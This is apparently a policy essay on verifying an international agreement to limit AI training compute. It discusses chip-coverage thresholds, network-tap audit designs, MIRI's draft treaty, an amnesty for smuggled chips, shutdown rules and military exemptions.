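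If an agreement set a fixed limit in operations, the models just below it would become more capable each year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the coverage they needed would keep rising. In a country with 20 million chips, limiting hidden chips to 2,000 would require 99.99% coverage. MIRI's draft treaty starts with a low threshold, requiring owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

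Astral Codex Ten argues that once researchers can train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware, no agreement between states that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It gives this as one of the main reasons not to let an agreement drag on, and suggests that both sides should get what they want from the deal within a few decades at most.

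Falling training costs weaken the relative argument less, as long as the legal labs improve too. The covert project would train a better model on its hidden chips each year, but so would everyone else. Falling costs are a bigger problem if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, since every project reaches that level sooner or later.

### Military work that needs few chips

Many military uses of AI fall far below these thresholds. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for facial and gait recognition, for tools that recover deleted data, and for systems that generate or detect deepfakes. None of these requires a frontier training run. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could have fitted eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on them, but would have needed about 2,500 years to repeat Grok 4's training.

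No realistic level of coverage could rule out work on this scale. Sixteen chips are less than a thousandth of 1% of a stock of 2 million. Even if a government verified every data centre in a country and every chip made there, it would still miss a few dozen chips kept in a locked room.

In larger military uses, by contrast, more chips mean more work gets done. An army that wanted a language model to read every message it intercepted would need far more than sixteen chips. The absolute number of hidden chips limits how much the army can do in secret, and the number relative to its opponent's chips matters if the two ever fight. But there is no point at which the army suddenly gains the ability, as there is with a bomb, so a significant quantity for military inference would be fairly arbitrary.

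### How much coverage each claim needs

The table uses a one-year deadline and assumes, except in the first row, that inspectors can explain all the work done on verified chips. Any unexplained work would raise the requirement. The row about leading labs assumes a rival with a tenth of the world's compute.

| Claim | Required coverage | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| These chips did not train a forbidden model | Any | Records account for everything the chips did |
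| Nobody in the country could secretly train a model of Grok 4's size, stock of 2 million | 98% | Hidden chips work as one pool at 40% of peak speed |
| The same, stock of 20 million | 99.8% | The limit stays fixed in operations |
| Nobody could secretly train a model as capable as Grok 4 three years from now, stock of 20 million | 99.99% | Algorithms improve about 2.7-fold a year, and the rival has the improvements |
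| Any secret project is too small to catch the leading labs | About 97.5% at either stock | Legal labs keep advancing, and nobody copies their models |
| We have more compute than they do | About 80%, if an error of 10% in the rival's total is acceptable | The estimate of unverified chips is off by no more than half |
| The army is not running an AI model in secret | Effectively 100% | Sixteen chips are enough |

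## Bringing domestic and smuggled chips under verification

Most of China's compute runs on Chinese-designed chips, which foreigners cannot test. Even if foreigners could verify the identity and location of every American chip in China, verification would cover far less than the 98% of compute needed to rule out a secret training run the size of Grok 4's.

Verifying the remaining chips requires methods that work on any hardware. Inspectors can monitor the cables and buildings around the chips, register the chips, or check that they are switched off. These methods need the consent of the government that controls the territory, so they suit a state that has agreed to be checked but might still cheat.

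### Watching the cables

Harack and colleagues describe two schemes for showing that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation itself. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading chips that lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither can read. It doesn't work on chips that lack the feature. The second puts the checking equipment in the network and seals the chips inside an enclosure, so it should work as well on a Huawei Ascend or a smuggled H100 as on a new Nvidia chip. They think this equipment might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas a new on-chip feature would need several years to spread through the stock of chips. They also say that the cost and difficulty of the network scheme at scale are not yet known.

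*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes a more detailed design of this kind. It starts with a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, in a guarded enclosure with only a monitored connection to the outside. Inspectors add a splitter to the optical cable, which copies the light signal, and feed the copy to a simple device called a network tap. The tap turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

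Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner fails the check. Otherwise the data goes into an audit room on the same site, cut off from outside networks, where the owner, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computers. Each set of computers repeats the job, for instance by giving the same model the same question, then compares the result with the recorded one and checks the job against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree, and it reveals little more than whether the sample passed.

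The design has three sets of computers because rival states can't be sure of each other's hardware. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, not its layout. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

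Harack and colleagues would instead send the sampled data to a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. One building is easier to guard than an audit room at every site, but owners would have to send secret data off-site, even if encrypted. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order".

The draft's target is for the verification equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. MIRI puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, China's stock of chips would be worth about $90 billion, so the equipment would have to cost less than $9 billion, and ideally less than $0.9 billion. These are hoped-for costs, since nobody has yet built the whole system.

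### What the samples can rule out

Each random check is another chance to catch a violation, so a clean record soon becomes strong evidence of compliance. After 3,000 random checks with no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of jobs broke the rules. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of jobs, so auditing takes little work even when there are many jobs.

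A secret training run needs a certain amount of compute, and a fixed share of the stock is a larger amount as the stock grows. If jobs are all the same size, a 0.1% share is 2,000 H100e in a stock of 2 million and 20,000 in a stock of 20 million. Those 20,000 are half of the 40,000 H100e that could repeat the Grok 4 run in a year. To keep the amount at 2,000 in the larger stock, inspectors would need ten times as many checks.

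Sampling also works only on traffic that the tap has captured. A cheat might send data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. The author thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much easier than stopping them entirely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a 70-billion-parameter model of 140 gigabytes would take about 35 years. Short written answers would still get through, at roughly 125 characters a second, so the scheme works better against training a secret model than against using one. To check that a machine has little room for a hidden model, inspectors could also fill its spare memory with random numbers and demand some of them back before the owner could fetch them from elsewhere.

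The draft is weakest on training. One commenter objected that repeating a job exactly requires the whole software stack to behave identically every time, and that this would slow down honest and dishonest work alike. The author replied that inference already repeats exactly if the owner logs a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. The author had demonstrated this on a small model. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. The author would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

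That order is awkward for an agreement meant mainly to limit training. Slower cables could fill part of the gap. When chips train a trillion-parameter model together, each full exchange of results is about 2,000 gigabytes and takes nearly 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, whereas a written answer is only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, which could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. The method needs physical access but only small changes to existing equipment. It is weaker against distributed training, in which chips exchange results less often.

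False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose inspectors run 3,000 checks a day and one in a thousand fails because of a software fault. They would get three alarms a day from an honest owner and would soon learn to ignore them. A cheating owner could then try to cause no more anomalies than the faults do. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, to determine whether each alarm came from error or malice, but it does not specify one.

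Costly monitoring also gives owners a reason to move their serious work to unmonitored chips, if any remain. Another commenter pointed out that the scheme fails if a state can build data centres that inspectors don't know about. The author agreed and called this an upstream problem that is more political than technical.

### Registering the chips that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the most complete published rules for bringing existing chips under verification. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Its limit on unregistered clusters is based on these thresholds. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to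 reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared site and hand over a register listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't hide working chips by reporting that they had failed.

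Owners would keep legal title to their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are if their owners could install the necessary security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. If a tenth of China's compute were in small clusters, the state would have to find space for 290,000 H100e and nearly 350 megawatts to run them, at the power use per H100e that Scher and Thiergart assume. Few governments could find that much spare capacity in 120 days, and MIRI accepts that moving chips could take longer than finding them.

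MIRI also considers a staged process, in which a state would declare sites above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Most chips are in large sites, so this would cover most of the compute quickly. But the state would have more time to break up its smaller clusters and hide them.

A government could look for undeclared chips using sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centres, sting operations and checks on repair shops. MIRI expects that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100.

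Most of these powers belong to the government being checked. Chinese police could find chips that a company had hidden from Beijing, but foreign inspectors also have to catch chips that Beijing has hidden from them. For that, they would depend on factory accounts, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Still, registering existing chips, unlike importing new verified ones, leaves fewer chips for a covert project.

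### Why anyone would register a smuggled chip

A Chinese company with a thousand smuggled H100s has little to gain by declaring them. Chinese law lets it buy them, so it has more to fear from the US government than from its own. Once the serial numbers are on a register, an investigator with Nvidia's sales records could trace each chip to its first buyer and from there to the smuggler. The company might lose its supplier and end up on a US blacklist.

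MIRI mostly proposes financial incentives. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity at the monitored site. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. Buying all the smuggled chips would cost about $21 billion, based on MIRI's price for new H100s and Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled total. Storing them would cost much less.

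Money would not remove the legal danger, so a workable scheme would probably also need an amnesty. The United States would promise not to use the register against owners who came forward by a deadline. An amnesty would reward smuggling and encourage more of it, because later buyers would expect another one. Excluding chips made after the announcement would help, and Nvidia knows when it made each chip. Washington could also let Nvidia repair registered chips, since Nvidia now refuses to repair smuggled ones. American politicians would find that hard to defend, but the chips are already in China, where no American official can seize them.

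It is harder to know how many owners would come forward. On the same estimate, they would have to register 94% of the smuggled compute to leave fewer than 40,000 H100e unregistered. But Epoch AI's range goes up to 1.6 million H100e, so if owners registered 500,000, as many as 1.1 million could remain unregistered.

The chips left unregistered after an amnesty would not be a random sample. Companies that use smuggled chips for ordinary business would be the most likely to register them, while a government planning a covert project would not register its own. An amnesty is therefore a poor way to catch a cheating state, though it is better at ruling out innocent cases.

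### Switching chips off

If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, MIRI's draft agreement requires the owner to switch it off. The chip must then be monitored, by inspectors or another approved method, to confirm that it stays off. This is technically the simplest check. A hall of 5,000 working H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and one with its chips switched off should draw almost nothing. Inspectors can use meters, cameras and seals to confirm that the chips are off, whoever made the chips, without learning anything about the work that used to run there. Scher and Thiergart point out more generally that physical access can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet.

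Shutting down chips whose use can't be verified means losing all the work they would have done. If an agreement started before anyone had working checks on use, the rule might apply to most data centres in both China and the United States. It would also undermine registration, since a company that expects inspectors to shut down whatever it declares has a strong reason to declare nothing. A government that wanted both the shutdown rule and registration would have to promise that registered chips could keep doing some kinds of work, perhaps connected only by slow cables.

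A shutdown is also easy to reverse. If a state expelled the inspectors and restarted 2 million H100e, it could finish a run of Grok 4's size in about a week. MIRI acknowledges that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would lengthen this delay, perhaps to a decade or more, but does not think the extra safety is clearly worth the loss. It also mentions options such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate the chips. Either would require a great power to let foreigners disable or seize its computers.

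### Military sites

Armies will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors copy the traffic on their classified networks, even as hashes. MIRI's draft agreement does not exempt military chips, but it lets the checks vary with how sensitive a site is. A secret facility might have more automated equipment, fewer visits and stricter security for inspectors. MIRI concedes that unequal treatment may look unfair. The rule about switching chips off would presumably apply here too, so an army that refused adequate checks would have to switch off its chips.

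Under the draft, a state that suspects a particular building can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But a council must approve each one by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bases.

MIRI modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is tougher on the most important point, the right to demand an inspection. Any member may demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The convention softens this right through *managed access*. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the perimeter. It may then remove papers, cover equipment,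 log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. Members had never used the procedure by the mid-2020s, so there is no evidence of how well it works under pressure.

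Managed access suits chemistry because a test can answer one question about a sample and reveal nothing else. Inspectors looking for AI work need to examine the computers, which the convention lets a host cover and log off. They could still limit how much computing a building can do by checking its power supply, which an army can show them without revealing its files. An H100 uses about 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with a 2-megawatt supply can run no more than about 1,700 of them. As chips become more efficient, the same supply will allow more computing. To learn what the chips computed, inspectors would need something like the audit room. Nuclear researchers have built similar devices that analyse radiation from a warhead and release only a yes or a no, but checking a warhead is a much narrower task than checking a data centre.

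The alternative is a declared, capped exemption. Each state would declare how many of its military chips will go unchecked and promise to have no other unchecked chips. An army would find this much easier to accept, and the exempt chips would at least be counted. The danger depends on how the cap compares with the training limit. The table uses the earlier assumption that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak speed.

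| Exempt chips (H100) | Time to reach MIRI's limit (10^24 operations) | Time to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 year | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 40,000 | 17 hours | 1 year |
| 150,000 | 5 hours | 3 months |

An exemption of 150,000 chips would be about 5% of China's stock, so a government could announce 95% coverage and still have enough unverified chips for a forbidden training run every three months. This is the same problem as before, except that the agreement would now protect the unverified chips. Under MIRI's much lower limit, almost any exemption large enough to be useful to an army would be too large, which may be a good reason for the draft not to offer one.

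With a limit near Grok 4's size, a small exemption could work. Exempt chips would count toward the same 40,000-chip allowance as everything else that inspectors can't see. If inspectors think the rival may have hidden 20,000 chips, and unexplained time on verified chips is equivalent to another 10,000, the exemption can't exceed 10,000. That would meet some military needs but probably not large-scale intelligence analysis.

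The cap would also have to fall as training takes less compute. After two years of the threefold annual improvement in training efficiency that MIRI cites, the 10,000 exempt chips could train a model to match Grok 4 in about five months instead of four years. The military would have to hand chips back just as AI became more useful to it. A state could also cheat by declaring civilian chips military and replacing them on the civilian side, unless inspectors counted every chip at the boundary and certified the destruction of each one that failed.

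Harack and colleagues suggest a third approach for further research. Inspectors would verify a data centre built into a shipping container and equip it for monitoring, and the army could then move it to an undisclosed place. This would keep the location secret while leaving some check on how the data centre is used. Nobody has shown that the monitoring would survive months in the hands of an army trying to defeat it.

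### Nothing of this kind is running yet

Governments could object that much of this exists only as designs. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres could not be verified if introduced today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. The tap design is version 0.2 of a draft, and its open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

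Some of the parts needed for verification already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its network. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Counting chips, filming the doors and metering the electricity could begin at willing data centres with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure processor to sit beside an existing AI chip in less than two years, and then fit it to chips already in use.

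These estimates depend on someone starting the work. MIRI said in late 2025 that it knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms in the year or more since an earlier study had put them two to five years away. The estimate of "several months" for a network device is probably right for a prototype but optimistic for equipment that must withstand the Chinese or American intelligence services.

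### What incomplete coverage is good for

Even a partial register would be better than the present estimates. If China declared only its largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips, outsiders would learn how many Ascends work and how many smuggled chips were in ordinary commercial use. They could then correct their estimates of Huawei's output, which differ by hundreds of thousands of chips. American declarations would give Beijing similar information about American chips.

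Both sides would also get practice. MIRI sketches a path in which the two governments first track their own chips, then exchange confidential lists of data centres and their capacities each year, and later test checks on how chips are used before any limit depends on them. Trials at commercial sites would show how often the equipment raises false alarms, which nobody can calculate in advance, and would give inspectors experience in telling harmless faults from serious ones.

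Finally, partial coverage leaves fewer chips for a covert project. With all 2.9 million H100e unverified, China could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in five days. If inspectors could account for 80% of the stock and all its use, the remaining 580,000 would need 25 days, and at 95% the remainder would need about 100. None of these delays would justify claiming that no such run had taken place. But a longer run requires more people to keep quiet for longer, and gives foreign intelligence more time to find it.
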